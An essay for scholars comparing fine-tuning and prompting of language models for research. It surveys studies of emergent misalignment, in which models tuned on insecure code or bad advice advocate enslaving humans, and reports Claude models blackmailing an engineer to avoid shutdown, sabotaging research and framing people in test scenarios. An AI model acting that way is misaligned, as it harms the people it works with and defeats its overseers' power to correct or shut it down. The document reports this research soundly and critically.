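N is the number of target tokens. In the "So long and thanks for" example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 and "that" 0.08. The loss for that token is 0.82 if the training text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". A token that the model predicted with certainty would have a loss of zero.

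The software then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. This slope is called the gradient. In the simplest version of training, each weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Suppose the text continues with "that". The model gives every possible token a score, then computes probabilities from the scores. The training step pushes the score of "that" up with a strength of 0.92, which is 1 minus its probability. It pushes the scores of "all", "the" and "your" down with strengths of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.15, which are their probabilities. The software traces these pushes back to the weights that produced the scores. The same weights help to predict many other sentences, so making one sentence more probable also changes the predictions for others. Both the case for fine-tuning and the main objection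 to it depend on this effect.

A fine-tuning run can be short. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained models on 5,400 examples in batches of 16, so one pass through the data takes about 340 steps.

Continued pretraining on raw text trains a model to predict every token. With supervised examples, such as questions paired with answers, the software usually computes the loss only on the answer, so the model uses the question as context but isn't trained to produce it. Raw pages from a medical journal therefore train a model to continue such pages. To train it to answer questions in the journal's manner, someone has to turn the pages into question-answer pairs and decide which question each page answers.

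Scholars can also test the model by keeping some texts out of the training set and periodically measuring the loss on them during training. If that loss falls along with the training loss, the model has picked up something the two sets of texts share. If it starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the model is memorising the training texts.

### Low-rank adaptation

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so most scholars who fine-tune use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter.

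Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA replaces it with

W + s × B × A

where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and s is a fixed scaling factor. B and A contain 65,536 numbers each, so the software trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the original. Their product is as large as W, but it can change the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions. That number is the adapter's rank. Vetter and colleagues used a rank of 32 and also compressed the frozen weights to four bits each.

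The adapter is a separate file. At 16 bits per number, the adapter for this matrix takes up about a quarter of a megabyte, compared with 34 megabytes for the matrix itself. A scholar can remove the adapter to restore the original model, which makes it easy to compare the model before and after training.

Even a small adapter can have large effects. Vetter and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which rank-1 adapters were enough to make a model give harmful answers on subjects far from the training data.

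### Tendencies that no single passage contains

A retrieved passage shows how one writer expressed an idea, but not how often writers of the period hedged, which diseases physicians usually grouped together, or how a reviewer typically moved from praise to blame. These tendencies exist only across many texts. Training suits them because each passage adjusts the model's weights, and adjustments that recur across passages add up, while those peculiar to one passage tend to cancel out.

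Teaching a model a style seems to take surprisingly little material. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 passages for $29.50. This brought its output close to the prose of 1905–1914, though expert readers could still often pick out the authentic text. Teaching a style is a more modest achievement than teaching new facts, and it involves the loss of provenance that Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann object to.

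### Classifiers for scholarly categories

The best-established scholarly use of fine-tuning produces labels instead of prose. A historian of science may want to know whether each citation in a corpus gives background, borrows a method or criticises the cited work. The usual approach starts with a full-context model such as SciBERT, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The software adds a layer that converts this list into one score per label, and trains it on sentences that people have labelled. The loss is the same as before, with labels in place of tokens. If the list has 768 numbers and there are three labels, the new layer has only 2,307 weights. Labelled sets can be small because pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs to tell sentences apart.

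Simons and colleagues report that specialised models such as BioBERT, SciBERT and MatBERT consistently do better than general-purpose ones when fine-tuned for tasks like this. The citation service scite has classified millions of citations in a similar way.

A historian who has measured a classifier's errors can also correct a count for them. Take the five thousand case reports on contagion, and suppose that the classifier labels 40% of them as favouring it. On a hand-labelled sample that played no part in training, it catches 90% of the reports that really favour contagion and wrongly includes 15% of the others. The true share is then

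(0.40 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.33

The historian can report that about a third of the case reports favoured contagion, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. Subtler categories require more training examples. To check whether there are enough, the historian can train on 100, 200 and 400 examples and see whether accuracy on the held-out sample is still rising.

The correction assumes that the hand labels are right. Simons and colleagues point out that many existing citation categories were designed for purposes such as research assessment and recommending references, with little attention to how contested citing can be. A classifier trained on those categories will reproduce them whether or not they suit the historian's question. If two historians often disagree about what counts as criticism, more training cannot resolve their disagreement.

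### A model that stays the same

A measured error rate is useful only as long as the model stays the same. A company can change or withdraw a commercial chatbot, but a scholar who fine-tunes a model with downloadable weights can keep a copy. With the same weights, context and software, the copy will compute the same probabilities years later, apart from small rounding differences between machines. If the program always picks the most probable token instead of choosing one at random, the text will almost always be the same too. An archive would need to keep the original model, the adapter, the training examples and the settings.

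Fine-tuning offers this advantage only when the model is open. Underwood and colleagues tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's paid service, which keeps the resulting weights on the company's computers, so anyone who wants to rerun their model depends on OpenAI as much as a ChatGPT user does. Full-context models are easier to preserve because, as Simons and colleagues note, they are smaller, often open-source and able to run locally. Archiving a model makes its results repeatable but doesn't make them correct, since the model can repeat the same error every time.

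### Training with and without a group of writers

Fine-tuning might also let historians run a kind of experiment they cannot otherwise perform. Underwood and colleagues give the example of the New Woman novel, which may have changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century. They propose, but do not carry out, an experiment that would train one model on texts that include these novels and another on texts that leave them out, then compare what the two generate about marriage.

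The experiment would need a control, because adding any novels to a training set changes the model. The second set should therefore contain the same quantity of other fiction from the same years. Vetter and colleagues use this kind of design to study the effects of bad medical advice. They train one model on bad medical advice and another on good medical advice, so that the effects of training on medicine cancel out. Each version would also need several runs, because training involves chance. If two runs on the same texts differ as much as runs with and without the novels, the difference can't be attributed to the novels.

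Pretraining raises another difficulty, which is harder to remove, because it probably included the New Woman novels and a century of commentary on them. The version fine-tuned without the novels has therefore probably still been trained on them. A stricter experiment would leave them out of pretraining as well. Even then, it would measure the novels' effect on a model's predictions, and scholars would need other evidence to connect that with the effect on readers.

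### When training changes more than intended

Fine-tuning spreads a style across subjects because they share weights, and it can spread other traits the same way. Betley and colleagues gave two well-known demonstrations in 2025. In one, which *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites, they trained a model on outdated bird names, and it began to behave in other respects as if it belonged to the nineteenth century, which a historian might welcome.

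In the other, more alarming experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing security flaws. The trained model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even advocated enslaving humans. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to harmful behaviour in general.

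Insecure code is only one of many causes. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, and slightly more so when the errors were subtle. Correct answers had no such effect. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

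Wang and colleagues trace this to pretraining, where the model learned from texts containing many kinds of speaker, including villains and people who give sarcastic bad advice. A model fine-tuned on wrong answers about cars can easily learn to predict them by imitating such a speaker more, but it then picks up the speaker's other habits too. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that seem to represent these characters. Strengthening the patterns made the original model misaligned, and weakening them suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

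Vetter and colleagues measured the effect in four open models with between 7 and 27 billion weights. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions between 17% and 35% of the time. Models trained on sound advice in the same fields did so 0 to 0.4% of the time. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because researchers chose the questions to bring out the behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set of questions alongside hundreds of others and found that this set almost always produced the worst scores.

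### Which training sets are risky for scholars?

Few scholars would train a model on advice written to do harm, but they might train one on a medical journal from 1850, which is full of treatments that a modern reader would call dangerous. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a training set in which a quarter of the health advice was wrong was enough to cause misalignment. It is uncertain whether a model would treat bloodletting as deliberate harm or as the medicine of its day.

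The form of the training data may matter as much as the content. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful patterns, and found stories of villains and domination. Training on these human-written texts did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on the same content did once a language model had rewritten it as instructions and responses. The cause could have been either the question-and-answer form or the machine-written wording. A result from Zhang and colleagues suggests it was the form. They trained models on chemistry questions from an online forum with answers written by people, and saw broad misalignment with the answers readers had rated lowest and, to a lesser extent, with those rated highest.

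This is a reason for historians to prefer raw pages when they want to convey a period's language. Converting the pages into questions and answers, as Underwood and colleagues did in one experiment, makes the model easier to question but may also make side effects more likely.

Fine-tuning on respectable content can also have side effects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, academic and factually defensible answers. When the training answers leaned towards free markets, the model's own answers moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and even holiday plans. Training on left-leaning answers moved them the other way.

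They also gave the models two sets of 85 questions that invited extreme views, and scored the answers from 0 to 1. On the right-wing set, the original model scored 0.09 and the model trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.28. A model trained only on chat about music, with a preference for country songs, scored 0.65. The model trained on right-leaning economics also scored higher than the original on the left-wing set, at 0.31 compared with 0.11. It seems to have become more likely to express extreme opinions of any kind.

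In another experiment, Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, changing the tone but not the content. The model trained on these answers became less likely to push back against users with dangerous delusions, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58. This should worry anyone who fine-tunes for style and assumes that substance won't change.

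When Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt, its answers shifted in the same direction as the fine-tuned model's, but much less. This supports the claim that fine-tuning instils a tendency more strongly than a few examples in a prompt do. Scholars who fine-tune a model therefore also get more of whatever their examples imply, including things they hadn't noticed.

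### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities the model already had. The loss measures only performance on the new examples, so it doesn't penalise an update that worsens the model's French or makes it less likely to admit doubt. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may partly explain emergent misalignment, if the new training overwrites earlier safety training and lets patterns from pretraining return.

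The damage from fine-tuning is uneven. Graham and colleagues' models changed by no more than one percentage point on a school mathematics test, even as their politics shifted. Vetter and colleagues found that up to 18% of answers were incoherent in models trained on harmful advice, compared with up to 7.5% in models trained on sound advice. A scholar therefore can't assume that because one ability is intact, the others are too.

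Fitting the training data more closely makes side effects more likely, at least when the data is harmful. In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the lower the training loss, the more misaligned the model became. They tried several learning-rate schedules, but none clearly reduced misalignment without worsening the model's fit to the data.

### How easily can the damage be undone?

In early work, Wang and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

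Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason for caution. They trained the model Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to repair the model, and it then resisted a second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

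The study did reproduce emergent misalignment, but it also shows that a superficial feature of the examples can determine how a model responds to training. A historian who compares a model tuned on long sermons with one tuned on short newspaper items may be measuring the effect of length.

### Good behaviour that carried over, and some that didn't

Anthropic has reported a case in which fine-tuning was meant to have broad effects. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a known fault of the Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios where the model controlled tools such as email, it sometimes did something seriously wrong to protect its goals, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. The table gives the average rate of such behaviour across three tests, for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

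| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with fuller ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

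Training on ten thousand examples of good behaviour in nearly identical situations barely helped. Training on the advice was far more efficient, although it was made up of ordinary conversations in which a person had the dilemma and the model had no tools to misuse. The advice's quality was crucial. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

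Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. Training on scenarios like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail in them. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that it helps to teach the reasons for good conduct along with examples. They say they cannot fully explain why their methods work, and that they tested them mainly on Anthropic's smaller models.

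Seven months later, their colleague Lindsey (2026) took a less hopeful overall view in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues reached their advice after trying many training sets that worked less well.

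Training on bad advice about cars affected answers about money, while training on thousands of examples of refusing to do wrong had little effect on almost identical cases. Nobody can yet tell from a training set's subject how far its influence will reach. Anthropic has many researchers and can run dozens of variants, but a historian with one corpus and one training run is much less likely to notice that the influence went too far or not far enough.

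### Training on one corpus and asking about another

A historian might tune a model on medical journals from around 1850 and then ask it about the parliamentary debates on quarantine. If the answer is hostile to quarantine, the hostility might reflect an outlook that physicians shared with politicians. It might equally be a side effect of the tuning, like the politics that came with country music, or a modern view left over from pretraining. The answer reads the same in each case, so the historian can use it to decide what to look for in the debates, but not as evidence of what they contain.

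The result of fine-tuning also depends on the original model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then fine-tuned them identically. The models ended up with different values. A historian who repeated the quarantine experiment with another company's model might therefore get a different answer from the same journals, and companies rarely disclose enough about earlier training for the historian to explain why.

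Classifiers are safer in one respect, since they output only labels and can't add unrequested opinions. But their error rates apply only to the corpus on which the scholar measured them. Suppose the historian takes the contagion classifier from journals of the 1850s to newspapers of the 1880s, where a third of the texts again favour contagion. It still catches 90% of them, but because the newspapers' language is looser, it now wrongly includes 25% of the others instead of 15%. It will label 47% of the newspapers as favouring contagion. If the historian corrects this figure with the old error rates, the estimate is 42%, which falsely suggests that support for contagion had grown since the 1850s.

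### Tests, comparisons and mixed data

Advocates of fine-tuning can answer much of this with better testing. For the classifier, researchers can label a fresh sample from the newspapers by hand and measure the error rates again. A generative model needs to be tested on held-out texts from the corpus that the questions concern. Held-out pages from the medical journals would not be enough, just as Anthropic could learn little about performance on unfamiliar scenarios from good scores on familiar ones.

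A second check is to give the same questions to the original model. If its answers are equally hostile to quarantine, the hostility didn't come from the journals. A third model, tuned on texts of similar length and date on other subjects, would show whether training on any old prose has the same effect.

Such comparisons reveal only the differences that someone thinks to look for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the search. Both models answer the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, such as one model hedging more. Another language model then scores new answers against that description without being told which model produced them. The method keeps only the differences that pass a statistical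 test, corrected for the number of tests.

To test the method, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt each of 36 personalities in turn. It identified the personality in every run, even using only prompts on other topics. They also tested a model whose makers had edited particular facts in its weights. On one collection of prompts, an average of 41 of the 135 proposed differences held up, so a narrow edit had detectable effects elsewhere. The method can find only differences that its prompts bring out, so a historian would have to supply prompts about the past.

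Scholars can also try to prevent side effects by mixing general material into the training set. The loss then includes ordinary questions and answers, so training penalizes updates that make the model worse at them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on harmful advice about finance, sport or medicine, with general chat making up half of each training set. Five showed negligible misalignment, but the sixth gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. The ideological shifts that Graham and colleagues found also persisted despite mixing. For historians, mixing has another drawback, because general chat data are written in the present-day language that the training was meant to get away from.

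Passing these tests once may not be enough if training continues. *Behavioral Couplings* describes models in which training on documents linked two behaviours, but the link appeared only when later fine-tuning on one behaviour brought out the other. A scholar who then trains a tested model on a second corpus should therefore run all the tests again.

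## The case for prompting: instruct a strong general model

Advocates of prompting use the strongest general model available and put their effort into the instructions, leaving the weights unchanged. They prefer this because a prompt is ordinary text, so readers can see what the scholar asked for and object to it, whereas nobody can tell what fine-tuning did to a model by reading its weights and has to run tests to find out. The main difficulty with prompting is that a small change of wording, or a change of model, can alter the output enough to change a study's conclusions.

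### How a prompt steers a model

In the expression p(next token | context; weights), a prompt changes only the context. Suppose the historian of contagion gives a model a case report from 1850 and asks whether the physician who wrote it favours or opposes contagion. The physician blames bad air but also recommends isolating the sick. The model might give "favours" a probability of 0.55 and "opposes" 0.45. If the historian adds a rule that recommending isolation counts as favouring contagion, the probability of "favours" might rise to 0.9.

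Worked examples have a similar effect. If the context contains three reports, each followed by a label, the most probable continuation after a fourth report is another label, chosen on a similar basis. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and prompting without examples zero-shot prompting. Both are forms of in-context learning.

The context can also hold whole documents. The leading models accept about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, so a historian can supply a complete diary instead of only the passages a search finds. The model may still overlook something in a text that long, but the historian knows that the whole diary was in the context.

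Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, recommend a standard order for prompts that label texts. For the case reports, it would look like this:

1. The task and the material, such as "Classify case reports from medical journals, 1845–1855".
2. A definition of each category, with signs that a text belongs to it (the author recommends isolation) and signs that it doesn't (the author blames the weather).
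3. A rule for borderline cases.
4. The exact form of the answer.
5. Five to ten labelled examples for each category.

Scholars often begin a prompt with a role, such as "You are a historian of medicine", but Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that this has little effect. They also suggest leaving the model's earlier labels in the context to keep later ones consistent, but the labels then depend partly on the order of the texts.

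### Readable, cheap and easy to upgrade

A historian can print the prompt in an appendix, and a critic who reads it might argue that the rule about isolation confuses a belief in contagion with ordinary caution. That rule would be much harder to spot in a training set of several thousand labelled reports.

Prompting also requires little technical skill. Simons and colleagues note that scholars can use generative models through a web page, whereas full-context models such as BERT usually need programming and further training. Social scientists have changed their habits accordingly. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) reports that, until recently, most work on labelling texts by computer went into building a custom classifier for each task.

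Prompting costs little. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. If each of the historian's five thousand reports is 800 tokens long and the instructions add 200, the input comes to 5 million tokens and costs $5. Answers of ten tokens each add 25 cents. The larger expense is the time spent testing prompts, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that labelling by hand can still be cheaper for a small project.

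Finally, the scholar can use the same prompt with each new model. Someone who has fine-tuned an older model would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new one to benefit from it.

### Do models label texts as well as people do?

The strongest evidence for prompting comes from Nakamura, Tan and Yean's *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text is about taxes or uses moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts per study. Each author labelled every text separately, without discussing hard cases. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, followed the same written instructions.

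They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance agreement. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61. All the models except Mistral 7B, the oldest, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the humans. In the other seven studies, the humans' average alpha was 0.28, and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 paid online workers, who agreed with the three coders less than the models did.

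The models had trouble with the same texts as the human coders. In the seven more reliable studies, a model's label matched a given coder's 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when they didn't. Better instructions helped both the people and several recent models. For a study of whether texts discuss an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64, but two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

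Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the human standard here is modest. A research team would normally train its coders and have them settle disagreements, which should raise their agreement with one another. The results do show that capable models can follow a codebook about as well as careful graduate students who have only the codebook. Whether a statistical result based on the models' labels would be right depends on which texts the models mislabel.

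### Small changes in the prompt

Early research found that models were sensitive to trivial details of a prompt's layout. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the layout of prompts but not their words, changing details such as capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after "Answer" and the numbering of options. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks, using models such as LLaMA-2 and Falcon. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so no single layout worked well in general.

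Those models are long out of date, but the problem remains. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, reworded a prompt in several ways without changing its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms moved the results by only about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Rearranging the clauses produced results 8 to 28 points away from those of the other versions. They compare this to surveys, where pollsters have long known that equivalent questions can get different answers.

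The effect of wording also depends on the task. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) tested 20 equivalent prompts on two older models and found much less variation when the task was identifying misinformation, which has a factual answer. Nakamura and colleagues found that most models were more sensitive to small prompt changes on texts that their human coders disagreed about. Wording therefore matters most in interpretive work, where scholars are most likely to want help.

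Even the number of texts in a prompt can change the results. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, asked models whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by people or by AI. They presumed that people had written all of them, because public chatbots did not yet exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none as AI-written in any of eight set-ups when it received them one at a time, but labelled between 11% and 13% as AI-written when it received them in batches of ten. Batching saves money because the instructions don't have to be repeated for every text, so a scholar might easily do it without expecting the labels to change.

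### From labels to false findings

A few wrong labels may not matter if the scholar only wants to find interesting documents, but they matter more when the labels go into a statistical test. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings produces a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it.

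They assembled 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, all with existing human labels. For each task they wrote or borrowed five to seven plausible prompts, some from earlier research and some reworded, and ran them on 18 models, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis they ran the same regression twice, once with the human labels and once with a model's, and checked whether both led to the same conclusion at the usual 5% significance level.

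A model's labels could lead to three kinds of error: a difference where the human labels showed none, no difference where they showed one, or a difference in the opposite direction. The overall risk in the table is the average of the false positive rate where there was no difference and the rate of missed or reversed differences where there was one.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
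|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The larger models missed far fewer real effects than the smallest, but they produced false positives just as often. Random labels rarely produced a false positive, because random mistakes affect both parties' manifestos equally. A model's mistakes are more systematic. If it tends to label any mention of business as right-wing, and one party mentions business more, its mistakes will create a difference between the parties.

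On one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure and still led to the wrong conclusion about half the time. The risk was no lower on tasks where human coders agreed more. This does not necessarily contradict Nakamura and colleagues' finding that models agree with people more when people agree with each other, because Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed and were measuring the conclusions of regressions rather than agreement on individual texts.

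They also found that using examples or more detailed instructions accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. That figure covers only the general type of prompt. Someone who wanted a particular result could get it by choosing among models and wordings. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and wording produced a significant difference, and for 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction.

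Some of the "false" positives may be small but real differences that analysis of the human labels narrowly missed. Baumann and colleagues checked for this and report that their estimates remained largely stable.

### Ten wordings, one false finding

A simple calculation shows why trying several prompts is risky even for an honest researcher. Suppose there is no real difference between two groups of texts, and each wording of a prompt has a 5% chance of producing a significant one. The chance that a wording gives the correct result is 0.95. If ten wordings are independent, the chance that at least one of them produces a false finding is

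1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 1 − 0.60 = 0.40

A researcher who tries all ten and reports the most interesting result therefore has a 40% chance of publishing a false finding, while readers assume the chance is 5%.

Real wordings are not independent, because the researcher uses all ten with the same model and the same texts, and most of the labels come out the same. An accidental imbalance in the texts will then affect every version. If the ten wordings produced identical labels, they would amount to a single test, and the chance of a false finding would be 5%. In practice the chance will usually lie between 5% and 40%, so 40% is a rough upper limit.

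The seven best models tested by Baumann and colleagues had an average false-positive rate of about 27%. With at least five prompts per model, there were 35 or more combinations of model and prompt for each hypothesis. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false finding per hypothesis would be close to 100%, but the actual rate was 69.7%.

But the same results show that 5% is too low a starting point. That figure would be right only if all errors were due to chance, but a model's labels can also be wrong in ways that favour one group. At GPT-4o's rate of 26%, a researcher who tries only one prompt runs a greater risk than the 23% faced by one who picks the best of five independent prompts at 5% each.

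### Do newer models solve the problem?

The newest models that Baumann and colleagues tested date from 2025, and later ones make fewer mistakes on some tasks. In the test with peer reviews, none of the five models released between mid-April and late May 2026 labelled more than 2% of the reviews as AI-written under any set-up that gave valid answers. However, fewer mistakes help a statistical analysis only if the remaining ones are unrelated to the groups being compared.

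Yang and Wang (2026) show this in *Benchmark Illusion* with a simulated drug trial in which the drug's true effect on side effects is 1.0. The least accurate of three annotators gets 15% of the labels wrong at random and gives an estimate of 0.62, the closest of the three to the true effect. The second is 93.6% accurate but tends to miss side effects in patients who took the drug, and the estimate falls to 0.37. The third is 93.8% accurate but misses them mostly in the comparison group, and the estimate rises to 1.43.

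They found the same kind of instability when eight open models labelled the texts from two published studies. One was a trial of a reading programme in 30 American primary schools. Human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44 on pupils' essays, but the eight models' scores gave effects ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The other had found that Russian state television was more likely to mention Russian officials in good economic news than in bad. Labels from two of the models reversed this finding.

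Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also report a reversal with current models. They studied whether legislators from one US party are more uncivil in their tweets than those from the other. After allowing for chamber and gender, the human labels showed slightly less incivility among Republicans. All ten prompted set-ups, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, showed more incivility among them, and eight of these results were statistically significant. A researcher who checked the finding by running several models would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

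Those models agreed partly because they made the same mistakes. When any two of the five best set-ups were compared, both had mislabelled an average of 52% of the tweets that at least one had mislabelled. Unrelated errors would have overlapped by about 13%. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found an average overlap of only 24% between the prompted models and RoBERTa, a full-context model that they had fine-tuned on hand-labelled tweets. RoBERTa's labels also gave nearly the same result as the human labels. All five prompted set-ups mislabelled the same 298 tweets, and RoBERTa labelled 182 of these correctly.

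Prompting did better on their other two datasets. In a study of political threats in articles, GPT-5.5 with worked examples came closer to the human result than RoBERTa did, and in a study of campaign advertisements, the best prompted models matched it. A scholar can't tell in advance how well prompting will do on a new project.

The model may also be biased about the people in the texts. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports this bias after testing 19 models. A historian comparing how newspapers described different groups could mistake the model's associations for the newspapers' own.

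### Hidden instructions and silent updates

Publishing a prompt reveals only the part of the context that the scholar wrote. In a chatbot, the company's system prompt comes before the scholar's prompt. It typically sets the tone of the answers, forbids some subjects and explains how to use tools such as web search. Developers train models to give it priority over the user's instructions. Users usually can't see it in the conversation, and the company can change it at any time.

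In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation early on 14 May, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then published Grok's system prompts on GitHub and promised stricter reviews of changes.

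People noticed this instruction because it produced absurd replies. One that affected only answers about South African politics could have gone unnoticed for much longer. A political scientist who used Grok that week to classify posts on the subject might have got distorted labels, even while correctly reporting their own prompt and the model's name. Published system prompts help, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that the published text is the one in use.

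Scholars can avoid much of this by sending their texts to the model through a programming interface, where they can usually write the system prompt themselves. They should then report the prompt. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, for example, reports that GPT-5-nano sometimes refused to classify large batches of texts. The researchers added a system prompt telling it to comply and included the exact wording in their replication files.

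Companies can also replace the model itself. OpenAI offers several versions of GPT-5.5, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that those with "latest" in their names change without notice. A scholar who labels half a corpus in March and the other half in June may therefore use two different models. If the first half contains the older documents, the change of model could look like a historical change. Even an improvement, which advocates present as a benefit of new models, makes earlier and later labels hard to compare if it comes in the middle of a project.

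A fixed version of a model can still give slightly different answers each time it is run, but this is usually a minor problem. When Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran Gemma 4 three times on the campaign advertisements, its accuracy scores were 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. They propose counting a replication as successful if its results fall within a range stated in advance, even if some labels differ. But a replication is possible only while the model is available, so they recommend models with downloadable weights.

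### Publishing the prompt and fixing it in advance

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's checklist for authors includes the full prompt and system prompt, the exact model version, the settings, the number of runs, the date of access and a summary of the other prompts tried. Without that summary, readers can't tell whether a result came from the first prompt or from the best of fifty.

A stricter solution is to commit to a prompt before seeing the results. Medical researchers and psychologists do something similar when they register a plan before collecting data. But a researcher can privately try many prompts on an existing language model and then register the one that gave the desired answer.

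Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose that researchers register their prompt, settings and analysis, then use the first suitable model released afterwards. Researchers can't tune the prompt to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register. In the ten months that Thomas and colleagues studied, a researcher who registered a plan on a random day would have waited two weeks on average for the next model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI.

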